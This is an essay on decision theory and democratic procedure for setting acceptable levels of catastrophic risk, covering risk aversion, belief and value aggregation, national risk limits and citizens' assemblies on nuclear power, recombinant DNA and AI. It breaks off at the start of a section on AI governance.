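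According to Mogensen, Buchak thinks it is not unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, though this is close to the limit. For the technology from the previous section, which is worth 10 if it works and −100 if it causes a catastrophe, someone who maximises expected utility would accept a chance of catastrophe of up to 9.1%. If we model Buchak's more cautious attitude by raising the chance of success to a power, that power is about 2.6, and someone with this attitude would accept up to 3.6%. Nearly the most caution that is reasonable therefore makes the limit about two and a half times stricter. Published estimates for influenza research differ by vastly more than that, so the choice of expert could matter far more there than the choice of risk attitude.

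The rule is also awkward for groups, because it seems to let the most cautious reasonable person decide for everyone. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, objects that a government may build nuclear reactors if the vast majority think the benefits outweigh the dangers, even though a reasonable person could be cautious enough to oppose them. Pettigrew would instead average people's risk attitudes, giving extra weight to the cautious ones. In Pettigrew's example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous slope, and the leader has to decide without consulting them whether to go on. Five would go on and three would turn back, but if the leader slips, everyone will be badly hurt. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

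Pettigrew leaves open how much extra weight the cautious should get. Suppose the eight climbers had to decide whether to accept our technology at a 5% risk, and five of them maximised expected utility while three squared the chance of success. If all eight counted equally, the group would accept it. The group would refuse only if each cautious member counted more than ten times as much as each of the others. A principle that gives the cautious more weight without specifying how much therefore won't settle many close decisions.

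Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, have a simpler explanation of why the leader should turn back, which is that people think it wrong to expose others to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why it seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its cash value, even if she might be cautious, since the ticket can't hurt her. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason to adopt other people's risk attitudes, except perhaps when we act as their legal proxies or elected representatives. So even on this sceptical view, a legislature may have a reason to reflect the public's risk appetite that a panel of physicists lacks, because legislators are elected to represent the public.

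Caution is also less clearly right when every option is bad. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that taking a bigger gamble for somebody else is sometimes permissible, and is easiest to justify when that person is vulnerable and has only bad options. During a pandemic that is killing millions, a government might reasonably approve a vaccine it would reject in a normal year.

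### When caution favours extinction

Longtermists often argue for reducing extinction risk because the future could contain enormous happiness. In his main argument, Pettigrew points out that it could also contain enormous misery, and that a cautious person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. He then imagines a donor who can support either a charity that makes extinction slightly less likely or one that makes a peaceful end to humanity slightly more likely.

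The model has four possible futures, and one unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column shows the weight each future receives from a donor who takes the probability of doing at least that well and raises it to the power of 1.5. This donor is less risk-averse than one who squares the probability. They would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new bird species, and otherwise none, about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

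| Future | Value | Chance | Weight for the cautious donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Someone who maximises expected utility should support survival. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, and preventing extinction makes both more likely in the same proportion. Cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 adds about a billion happy years on average. But the cautious donor's rule divides the weight of the best outcome by more than 300 and raises the weight of the worst by half. The miserable future then counts almost five times as much as the happy one, so she should prefer the charity that works towards extinction.

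Pettigrew then argues that this may apply to bolder donors too. If people's choices should give extra weight to the risk attitudes of the more cautious people affected, and most people are fairly cautious, then perhaps everyone should give to the same charity. Pettigrew doesn't endorse this. Many readers will conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's values or with the moral theory, and Pettigrew is undecided between the two.

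The result depends on numbers that nobody knows. The same cautious donor would support survival if the chance of the miserable future were 1 in 30 million instead of 1 in 10 million, or if the happy future were three times as valuable. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that there are better ways to avoid a miserable future, such as working against permanent totalitarianism. If two actions reduce the chance of misery equally, everyone should prefer the one that makes a good future more likely to the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever their attitude to risk. They also think that people who tried to hasten extinction could easily make a miserable future more likely.

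Still, the argument is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that a cautious public will make policy safer, as Cremer and Kemp tend to. It combines the public's caution with longtermist values, which few citizens share. A citizen who cares mostly about people alive today will probably think extinction is about the worst thing that could happen, and the more cautious she is, the more she will want to prevent it. But if she thinks a permanent world dictatorship would be worse, caution may lead her to reject surveillance that could have stopped an engineered pandemic. A government can't tell which risk to reduce from a survey showing that people dislike risk. It also has to know which outcomes they fear most, and it shouldn't combine the public's caution with somebody else's view of which outcomes are worst.

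### People who don't exist yet

People who haven't been born can't vote, join an assembly or sit on an expert panel. Buchak's rule seems to offer them some protection, because we don't know their risk attitudes and so would have to be cautious on their behalf. But our choices also affect who will exist and what those people will be like.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman choosing when to have a child. If she has one in her turbulent twenties, the child will have an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and will grow up to dislike risk. If she waits until her thirties, she will have a different child, who is sure to have a fairly good life but will grow up to love risk. She is supposed to respect the risk attitude of the child she has, but by the first child's attitude she should have waited, and by the second's she should not have. A government that reshapes an economy,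 or permits a technology that does, could face the same problem with whole generations.

Mogensen finds a further problem, which is that the decision can depend on whether we first evaluate each person's gamble or first add up everyone's welfare in each outcome. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok each have a welfare of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other nothing. Both are cautious and square the probability of the better outcome when they value a gamble. The toss is therefore worth only a quarter of 11, or 2.75, to each of them, and both would rather keep their 5. But their total welfare would be 11 however the coin lands, compared with 10 now, so even a very cautious planner who looks only at totals would toss the coin.

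Starting with each person's gamble respects their attitude to risk, but it requires everyone to have a welfare level in every outcome. Someone who will be born only if humanity survives has no welfare level in an outcome where humanity goes extinct. Starting with totals avoids this problem, but the coin toss shows that it doesn't respect anyone's attitude. Mogensen concludes that respect for other people's risk attitudes may be irrelevant to choices about the distant future. Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* makes the related objection that Buchak's method can recommend options that everyone affected would rationally reject.

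Future people still count, and a legislature can include what will happen to them when it values the outcomes. Later generations would probably object to reckless gambles, as Porter and Gibbons argue, but they would also inherit the benefits of a successful technology, so they may not want every gamble refused. An expert or assembly that claims to speak for the unborn is using the risk appetite of someone alive today, who ought to defend it as their own.

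### Three voters and one project

Even among living people who can all vote, the order in which we combine their opinions can decide the outcome. Suppose Carla, Dev and Elsa must decide on a project that might cause a catastrophe. Each has an estimate of the risk and a limit on how much they will accept.

| | Estimate of the risk | Highest acceptable risk | Vote on own estimate | Vote if the risk is 3% |
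|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1% | 2% | Approve | Reject |
| Dev | 8% | 10% | Approve | Approve |
| Elsa | 8% | 2% | Reject | Reject |
| Result | Median 8% | Median 2% | Approved 2–1 | Rejected 2–1 |

If they simply vote on the project, they approve it by two to one. If they instead use the median of their estimates and the median of their limits, the estimate is 8% and the limit is 2%, so they reject it. If they all accept an expert's estimate of 3%, Carla changes her vote and the project loses by two to one, even though 3% is much lower than the group's median estimate.

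Carla and Dev make up the majority, but they support the project for different reasons. Carla supports it only because she thinks it is fairly safe, while Dev thinks it is dangerous and wants it anyway. If Carla has underestimated the danger, the project has gone ahead with the support of someone who would have opposed it had she known the actual risk.

The results differ because the voters disagree about both the risk and the limit. Once they share an estimate of the risk, a majority will approve the project exactly when that estimate is no higher than the median limit, so voting on the project and combining the limits must give the same answer. Having experts supply the probability has this advantage, but it also gives them a lot of power. These three voters would unanimously approve a project if experts put its risk at 1.9% and reject it if they put the risk at 2.1%.

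### What the theorems prove

Even a unanimous vote can hide this kind of disagreement. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country deciding whether to let an international organisation build a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some citizens expect the bridge to end their traditional way of life, and welcome that. The rest value that way of life and expect the bridge to change very little. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it, because the two groups' reasons for wanting it conflict.

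Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and being killed at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. The duel is then worth at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each of them, so both want to fight. But if we average their values, either result is worth (1 − 5) / 2 = −2, so calling off the duel is better no matter who is more likely to win. Society would favor the duel only if it gave one man's values more than five-sixths of the weight.

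The impossibility theorems show that this problem is general. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers a group whose beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and whose values depend only on their values. The group must also adopt any belief that all its members share, and never choose an option when everyone prefers another available one. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that a group can meet all these conditions only if one member dictates its beliefs.

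Mongin's 1995 theorem assumes that a group must choose as a single person who maximises expected utility would, and must follow its members whenever they all prefer one option. If the members differ enough in both beliefs and values, the group has to adopt either one member's probabilities or one member's values. If the unanimity condition is made somewhat stronger, no rule can meet both conditions.

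Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid the problem by weakening that condition. They require society to be indifferent between two options when all its members are, but only if the members agree on the relevant probabilities. They prove that this holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities and its values a weighted sum of their values. So society can combine beliefs and values separately, and it no longer has to approve the duel.

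The theorem allows different weights for beliefs and for values, so a society could give experts all the weight on probabilities and citizens all the weight on values. It also allows the reverse, or one person dictating both, and ruling out a dictator requires further conditions. The theorem removes an objection to dividing the work between experts and citizens, but it doesn't establish who should do which part.

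The best reason for letting experts set the probabilities comes from outside the theorem. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) point out in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that tastes can't be wrong, but if two people hold incompatible beliefs, at least one of them may be mistaken. It makes sense to rely on the people least likely to be mistaken. This supports relying on experts only to the extent that they know more, which is hard to establish for an unprecedented catastrophe.

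A risk limit isn't quite a value in the theorem's sense either. Elsa's 2% depends partly on how much good she expects the project to do, which is a belief that an expert might correct. An assembly that votes only on a limit therefore mixes beliefs and values again. The theorem also assumes that everyone maximises expected utility, so it doesn't cover the risk attitudes that Buchak describes. Afryea and Beom-seok agree completely about the coin and about what each result is worth, but the order of combining still changes the decision, so giving everybody the same probability doesn't remove that conflict.

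A weighted average is not always a sensible way to combine beliefs, either. In an example adapted from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white, look at it secretly and put it back. Someone then asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Both have drawn white, so each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other did too, and answers 10%. The average is 10%. But anyone who knows the set-up can work out from these answers that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) shows that the condition in the 2004 theorem can similarly conflict with what everyone would want after pooling their information.

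If the two people told each other their answers, both would immediately see the truth. This is a good reason to let experts compare evidence before anyone combines their numbers, as the IDEA protocol does. The formula for combining them also matters. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, argues that a group should combine beliefs geometrically if it wants to revise them consistently as evidence arrives. If two experts put a risk at 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric average is about 1%. With a limit of 2%, the statistician's choice of average could decide whether a committee approves the project, even if the committee has settled whose values count.

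### Two limits that governments have set

Some governments have chosen a single risk appetite for everyone without solving any of these puzzles. In 1953 a storm flood killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands, and the government appointed a committee to decide how strong the dikes should be. The mathematician David van Dantzig compared the cost of higher dikes with the damage they would prevent. The committee recommended that the dikes protecting the most populous part of Holland should withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. Parliament later put flood standards into law and set less demanding ones for many areas along the rivers.

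Since 2017, Dutch law has aimed to ensure that by 2050 nobody living behind the main flood defences faces more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. The standards are stricter where a flood would kill many people at once or do great economic damage. Engineers estimate the probabilities and costs, and the law sets how much risk is acceptable. Someone in Rotterdam who would accept more risk in return for lower taxes can't opt out, but she can vote for a party that wants to change the standard.

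The Dutch risk limit for floods is ten times as lenient as the one for new chemical plants. This could be because dikes are expensive and because nobody profits from the risk of flooding, while companies profit from chemical plants. The Dutch don't have a single risk appetite for all deadly hazards, so a legislature couldn't simply apply the flood limit to artificial intelligence or influenza research.

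Britain left the numbers to a regulator. From 1983 to 1985, Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, held a long public inquiry into a proposed nuclear reactor, Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. Layfield's report supported the reactor but also recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, which regulated nuclear safety, should publish guidance on how much risk was tolerable. The Executive did so in 1988, invited comments, and issued a revised version in 1992:

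| Yearly chance of death | How the Executive treated it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers should ordinarily face |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any large industrial plant should impose on a member of the public |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

Between the upper limits and the broadly acceptable level, an operator must reduce the risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. The Executive called such risks "tolerable", meaning that people will live with them for the benefits if they trust somebody to control the risks.

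The Executive based its upper limits largely on dangers people already faced, such as the most hazardous jobs and road accidents. That is weak evidence of what people would choose, since a miner may have had no better job on offer. The limits were also published too late for the decision on Sizewell B, which ministers approved in 1987. But citizens could at least read the numbers and challenge them, which they couldn't have done with an unpublished judgement by nuclear inspectors.

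Both countries set limits for their own voters, but the danger can cross borders. In April 1986, while Layfield was still writing the report, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. No British inquiry had considered how safe that reactor should be, but rain brought some of its fallout down on British hills, and the last restrictions on selling sheep from the affected farms ended only in 2012.

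## What citizens have done with expert risk estimates

Citizens can set a sensible limit on a risk only if they understand the estimate that the limit will be compared with. Psychologists have tested how well experts and laypeople judge risks, and several governments have asked groups of citizens for advice on dangerous technologies.

### Are experts better judges of risk?

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than the public does. Most of the researchers had compared the two groups' answers without checking either group's against the facts. The groups probably also differed in age, sex and education, which affect how people see risks.

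Only one study had tested accuracy. In 1985 Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 15 experts and three groups of laypeople to rate the risk of 30 hazards, including smoking, surgery and nuclear power. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.92 with the number of deaths each hazard caused per year, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. But the researchers asked for ratings of risk, not numbers of deaths, so some laypeople may have rated a hazard higher because its victims hadn't chosen it. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, also doubt that anyone could be an expert on mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans at once.

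The same three researchers had already run a better test. In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) asked life insurance underwriters and university students how often various conditions kill people. The underwriters did slightly better on several measures. Both groups ranked the dangers fairly well, but they overestimated the chance of dying from them and underestimated how much deadlier some were than others.

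Wright and colleagues think experts learn to judge probabilities only when they regularly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback, and their probabilities are very accurate. An underwriter may wait 20 years to discover that a customer was a bad risk, and trainee underwriters are marked on how closely they agree with their seniors. But feedback isn't always enough. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet they are no better than anyone else at judging how often certain hands come up, perhaps because they have no reason to pay attention.

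Experts can still learn about rare events if somebody investigates each one carefully. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, compared 36 experienced helicopter pilots with 28 trainees. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy, which removed many of the social differences that had spoiled earlier studies. The experienced pilots, who received a detailed report on every accident and discussed it with each other, had a better idea than the trainees of which dangers were more common. But pilots with more flying hours tended to choose the riskier option in imaginary flights. A passenger might reasonably trust an experienced pilot's estimate of a danger without wanting to share that pilot's risk appetite.

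The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a test of expert and lay forecasts on a real disaster. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports forecasts by 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople, nearly all made in early April 2020. The experts were mostly statisticians, modellers, doctors and epidemiologists. The table gives the median forecasts for the United Kingdom by the end of 2020. "Numerate" laypeople scored in the top quarter on a test of skill with numbers.

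| | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |

The experts' predictions were clearly more accurate than the laypeople's, especially on infections and the death rate, and even laypeople who were good with numbers did worse than the experts. But the experts were still far too confident. For each of four quantities, everyone gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the four answers on average, but the experts' contained 1.8 and the laypeople's 0.5. Only 36% of the experts gave a range for deaths that contained the true number, so a ministry that prepared for the worst case in a typical expert's range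 would have planned for too few deaths.

Results from the 2022 tournament on existential risk support the same conclusion. The organisers also questioned a sample of educated members of the public, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that this group did about as well as the bottom 3% of the tournament's participants on questions with known answers. But individual specialists and superforecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

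These results are a good reason not to ask citizens for their own estimates of pandemic risk. They are less informative about extinction risk, where experts may have less of an advantage in choosing the final number because nobody gets any feedback. All of these studies also tested people who hadn't spent days hearing evidence. Members of an assembly would have the experts' figures in front of them, so the important question is how they would use those figures. Most of the evidence about that comes from a few real cases.

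### Nine residents and recombinant DNA

In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists insert genes from one organism into another. Some biologists feared that the work could create a dangerous microbe. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is located, held two crowded public hearings. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, for which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) required P3 or P4 containment, the two highest of four levels.

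The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. Some people wanted a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. Sullivan rejected this in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a board of scientists. Sullivan instead appointed nine residents, none of them research scientists, although several worked in public health.

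The board had two months but needed longer, and the council extended the moratorium by three more. The members spent more than 100 hours on the subject and heard scientists from both sides. Nobody could give them a reliable probability that a dangerous organism would escape, so they couldn't compare an estimate with a limit. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories, under the NIH's guidelines and some extra rules, several taken from other groups' reports. The council made the recommendations law in February. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the dispute, told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them.

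Scientists have used the technique for decades, for example to make insulin, without causing the epidemics some of them feared. This suggests the board was right to let the work continue, but it is weak evidence that the nine residents judged the probability well, since a board that tossed a coin would have had an even chance of making the same decision.

The extra rules are better evidence of what laypeople can contribute. According to the National Library of Medicine, Cambridge went beyond the national guidelines by requiring safety training for workers and by giving laboratory technicians a representative on each institution's safety committee. Technicians would probably have been among the first to catch anything that escaped, and the board could see that they should have a say without knowing how likely that was. The board also wrote that the value of knowledge can't justify exposing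 the public to risks unless informed citizens are willing to accept them.

Cambridge kept citizens involved after the decision. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes three members of the board advising a new citizens' committee on how to monitor the research. The main weakness was that the city manager, Sullivan, had picked all nine board members himself. He seems to have chosen well, but a city manager who wanted a ban or wanted to please Harvard could have chosen differently.

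### Scores and weights for radioactive waste

The British government created the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) in 2003, after earlier plans for burying waste had failed, to recommend what to do with waste that would stay dangerous for many thousands of years. IEMA (2006), a professional body for environmental specialists, put the amount at about 470,000 cubic metres. CoRWM had about a dozen appointed members with varied backgrounds, so it wasn't a citizens' assembly, but it consulted the public through citizens' panels, discussion groups and a schools project.

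The committee compared the options using multi-criteria decision analysis. In this method, specialists score each option on each criterion, such as safety or cost. Other people decide how much weight each criterion deserves, and an analyst multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, specialists give deep burial 8 out of 9 for the safety of distant generations and 3 for how easily people could retrieve the waste if they found a better way to treat it. They give guarded surface stores 3 for safety and 8 for retrieval. Someone who gives safety 70% of the weight scores burial at 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5 and storage at 4.5. Someone who gives safety 40% scores burial at 5 and storage at 6. The two can accept the same specialist scores and still disagree, and both can see that the choice depends on whether safety gets more than half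 the weight.

In the real exercise, geological disposal (burial deep underground) did better than long-term storage under a wide range of weights, so the members could reach a recommendation without settling all their disagreements about values. Testing different weights has a considerable advantage over a simple vote, which wouldn't have shown whether the majority depended on one contested weight.

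The method separates facts from values less cleanly than it seems. A safety score of 8 combines how likely a leak is with how much harm it would do, and a specialist who dislikes risk may have given 8 where a colleague would have given 9. If the specialists had stated probabilities, the members could have applied their own caution. Some scientists thought the committee neglected expertise in general. In 2005 one of its scientific members resigned and the government dismissed another, after both had criticised the committee's approach.

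CoRWM's *Managing our Radioactive Waste Safely* (2006) recommended geological disposal, with secure storage during the decades it would take to build a repository. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the committee as reporting that "a large majority" of members, though not all, were confident enough in the long-term safety of disposal. *Nuclear risk management on stage*, an account by analysts who worked on the scoring and weighting, calls the recommendations remarkably well received.

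The government accepted the main recommendation within three months and later invited communities to volunteer as sites. The process went furthest in Cumbria, in north-west England. Two district councils there wanted to continue in 2013, but the county council voted to withdraw. Britain still has no repository. CoRWM had helped settle how the country should dispose of its waste, but the people who would live above it had to be asked separately. They had good reason to weigh things differently from a national committee.

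### Asteroids and reactors

Asteroids should be an easier subject, because astronomers can count them and calculate their orbits. In November 2014 NASA paid for day-long forums in Phoenix and Boston. Fewer than 200 residents took part in total. The organisers chose them from a pool of applicants to get a mix of ages, incomes and education levels, and gave them background material on the size of asteroids and the damage they could do.

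The participants discussed how to find dangerous asteroids, how to deflect one, and whether NASA should practise by capturing a small asteroid whole or by taking a boulder from a larger one. Most preferred the boulder, and NASA chose that design in March 2015. But NASA's engineers had their own reasons for preferring it, so it is hard to tell how much the forums influenced the choice. The government dropped the mission two years later. The forums suggest that laypeople can follow a technical briefing and give useful reasons, but choosing between two spacecraft is a poor test of whether they can set a limit on catastrophic risk.

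South Korea's deliberation on nuclear power was a much better test, because a serious accident was one of people's main fears. Moon Jae-in had promised during the 2017 presidential campaign to cancel two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. By the time he took office, they were more than a quarter built and had cost about 1.6 trillion won (roughly $1.4 billion). The government stopped construction and said it would follow the conclusion of a citizens' panel.

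The organisers telephoned about 20,000 people, and roughly 6,000 were willing to take part. They chose 500 of them to match the population in age, sex and opinion about the reactors. Supporters and opponents contributed to the briefing material and argued their case in person. The supporters emphasised the cost and reliability of electricity, while the opponents pointed out that many reactors already stood close together near the large cities of Busan and Ulsan. After a month of study, 471 people completed a final three-day meeting in October.

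| | Resume construction | Cancel the reactors | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Final vote | 59.5% | 40.5% | not an option |

As most of the undecided participants chose a side, support for the reactors grew by about 23 percentage points and opposition by 13. People in their twenties changed most, from about 18% in favour to 57%. By the end, participants answered roughly twice as many factual questions correctly as at the start. The government accepted the result and construction resumed.

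This result fits poorly with two opposing views of the public. Only six years after the Fukushima disaster in neighbouring Japan, these citizens became more willing to accept nuclear reactors as they learned more, although Breyer and Sunstein worry that the public panics about dramatic dangers. The citizens also approved a project that their president had wanted to cancel, whereas Cremer and Kemp expect citizens to make decisions more cautious.

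The vote is not a measure of risk appetite, though. Cancelling the reactors would have wasted a great deal of money, and someone who would have opposed them at the planning stage could reasonably want to finish them once they were partly built. In the same final survey, 53.2% of participants wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power. The vote also did not set a maximum acceptable probability of an accident that a regulator could apply to the next reactor.

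### The Odyssean Process

The Odyssean Institute (2023), in *The Odyssean Process*, proposed a way to connect expert elicitation to citizens more directly. The institute is a think tank that works on existential and catastrophic risks. Its process has three parts:

- Experts identify the main trends and uncertainties through a structured elicitation designed to reduce bias.
- Modellers simulate many possible futures and test how different policies would do in each.
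- About 100 randomly chosen citizens discuss their values, the possible solutions and the uncertainties, use the models to look for policies that meet several goals at once, and make the final recommendation.

The modelling follows decision making under deep uncertainty, an approach that researchers at RAND developed. Analysts look for policies that would do acceptably in most of the futures they can imagine, rather than trying to predict the most likely one. Suppose one policy scores 10 in three futures and 0 in a fourth, while another scores 7 in all four. If the futures are equally likely, the first policy has the higher average, 7.5 against 7. But if citizens have said that any score below 5 would be a disaster, only the second policy always avoids one.

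Citizens can compare policies this way without a probability of human extinction, which partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who think nobody can estimate that probability reliably. But somebody still has to choose which futures to include. A modeller who omits a future treats it as impossible, and one who includes every imaginable catastrophe will make any bold policy look reckless. The method also builds in considerable caution, which an assembly might not want if it understood the alternatives.

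When the Odyssean Institute presented the idea on a forum for effective altruists, one commenter objected that ordinary citizens couldn't check such sophisticated models, so whoever controlled the modelling could control the result while the assembly made it look democratic. The commenter suggested using several rival teams of experts or having the citizens supervise the modelling. The institute replied that citizens would deliberate on their own before seeing the experts' findings, so that the findings wouldn't shape their values, and would then learn about the limits of models. The first part of this reply is convincing, but learning about the limits of models doesn't enable anyone to find a mistake in a particular one. Rival teams would be more useful, since they would have a reason to look for each other's mistakes.

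Another commenter doubted that assemblies suit this kind of subject, because their best-known successes, such as Ireland's on abortion, concern moral questions. The commenter added that public involvement in British planning decisions lets residents block buildings that would benefit many other people. The institute answered that deciding which risks to take, and whom to protect first, is also a moral question. The planning example also fits the Cumbrian vote much better than it fits a national assembly chosen by lot, since few members of such an assembly would live next to any given building site.

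The same commenter asked for an example of a past decision that the process would have improved. The Odyssean Institute had none, because nobody had combined all three parts before. It has since started its first full run, on AI. According to the institute, experts carried out foresight exercises on AI risk in February 2026, and a National Citizens' Assembly on AI in the United Kingdom was due to end in November. No outcome appears to have been published by 5 December 2026.

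When the results come out, the record of how the members reached their recommendations will be more informative than the recommendations themselves. Readers couldn't tell from a list of popular policies, such as more testing and better regulation, whether the members had used the experts' estimates. A useful record would include whether the members saw a single estimate or a range, which experts spoke to them, whether they set any limit on the risk, and how their views changed.

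### An evening at Harvard

A March 2026 survey gives some idea of how strongly the choice of speaker could affect such an assembly. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote about the danger of advanced AI. The event had a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes of audience questions.

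*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience taken before and after the event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, assuming companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered both times.

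The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This makes the change look larger than it was, because a few people near the middle can move a median into the next range. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
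|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row represents only two people who changed their minds, too few to conclude that the counterarguments persuaded experts. The first row matters more for an assembly, since most people chosen by lot would be newcomers too. The newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares interpret the rise in confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. That may be true, but persuasive speakers usually make people more confident whether or not they are right.

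The audience wasn't a deliberative body, and Kestin and Soares don't claim that it was. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in a 2023 survey with similar wording. The only advocate they heard was Soares, who co-wrote the audience survey. Kestin presented the opposing arguments, but no expert was there to defend them. The audience had about an hour, didn't discuss the evidence in small groups and had no decision to make.

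The newcomers moved by 12 points in an hour, whereas specialists and superforecasters in the forecasting tournament argued for months and barely influenced each other. Willingness to learn is desirable in an assembly, but it also makes the members easier to steer. If an hour with a persuasive sceptic would have moved them just as far in the other direction, their final estimate would mostly reflect whom the organisers had invited. An organiser could test for this by splitting the members into two groups that hear the same experts in opposite orders. If the groups still disagreed at the end, the order of the speakers would be a likely reason.

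### Narrow questions and ignored answers

Even a well-balanced panel can answer only the question it is given. The Korean citizens had to choose between finishing two reactors and abandoning them, and many who wanted to finish them also wanted less nuclear power. A government that published only the result on the two reactors could have presented it as enthusiasm for nuclear power. CoRWM warned that its recommendation covered existing and unavoidable waste, and shouldn't be taken as approval for new reactors, which raised different ethical questions. Ministers nevertheless decided in 2008 that the same repository could also take waste from new reactors.

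The public's estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on the format of the question, and the way organisers present a number can matter as much. Organisers should therefore probably show an assembly every estimate in several forms, such as "1%", "1 in 100" and a comparison with a familiar danger. If members accept a risk in one form and reject it in another, they aren't ready to set a limit. Showing several forms would also be a better check on probability neglect than telling members to stay calm.

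Governments also don't always follow citizens' recommendations. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, praises the French Citizens' Convention for Climate for turning a distant emissions target into concrete policies. But President Macron, who had promised to pass on the convention's proposals "without filter", rejected some and weakened others. In 2021 the members rated the government 3.3 out of 10 on average for how it had taken their proposals into account.

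Rejecting a proposal isn't necessarily undemocratic, since voters elected the president but not the convention. Rejection does more harm when the government had promised to accept the result, because citizens who gave up months of weekends will reasonably feel cheated and others will be less willing to volunteer. Xiyue suggests that assemblies could also judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. In France, that would have let citizens examine the president's reasons for each change. South Korea's government avoided the problem by saying in advance what it would do with the vote and keeping to that, even though the result went against the president's own promise.

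## Who sets the acceptable level of catastrophic risk from AI

South Korea's government knew which two reactors it was deciding about and had the power to stop them. No government has that kind of control over advanced AI. A few companies, most of them American, decide when to train a more capable model and when to release it, and a bad enough mistake could harm people in every country.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

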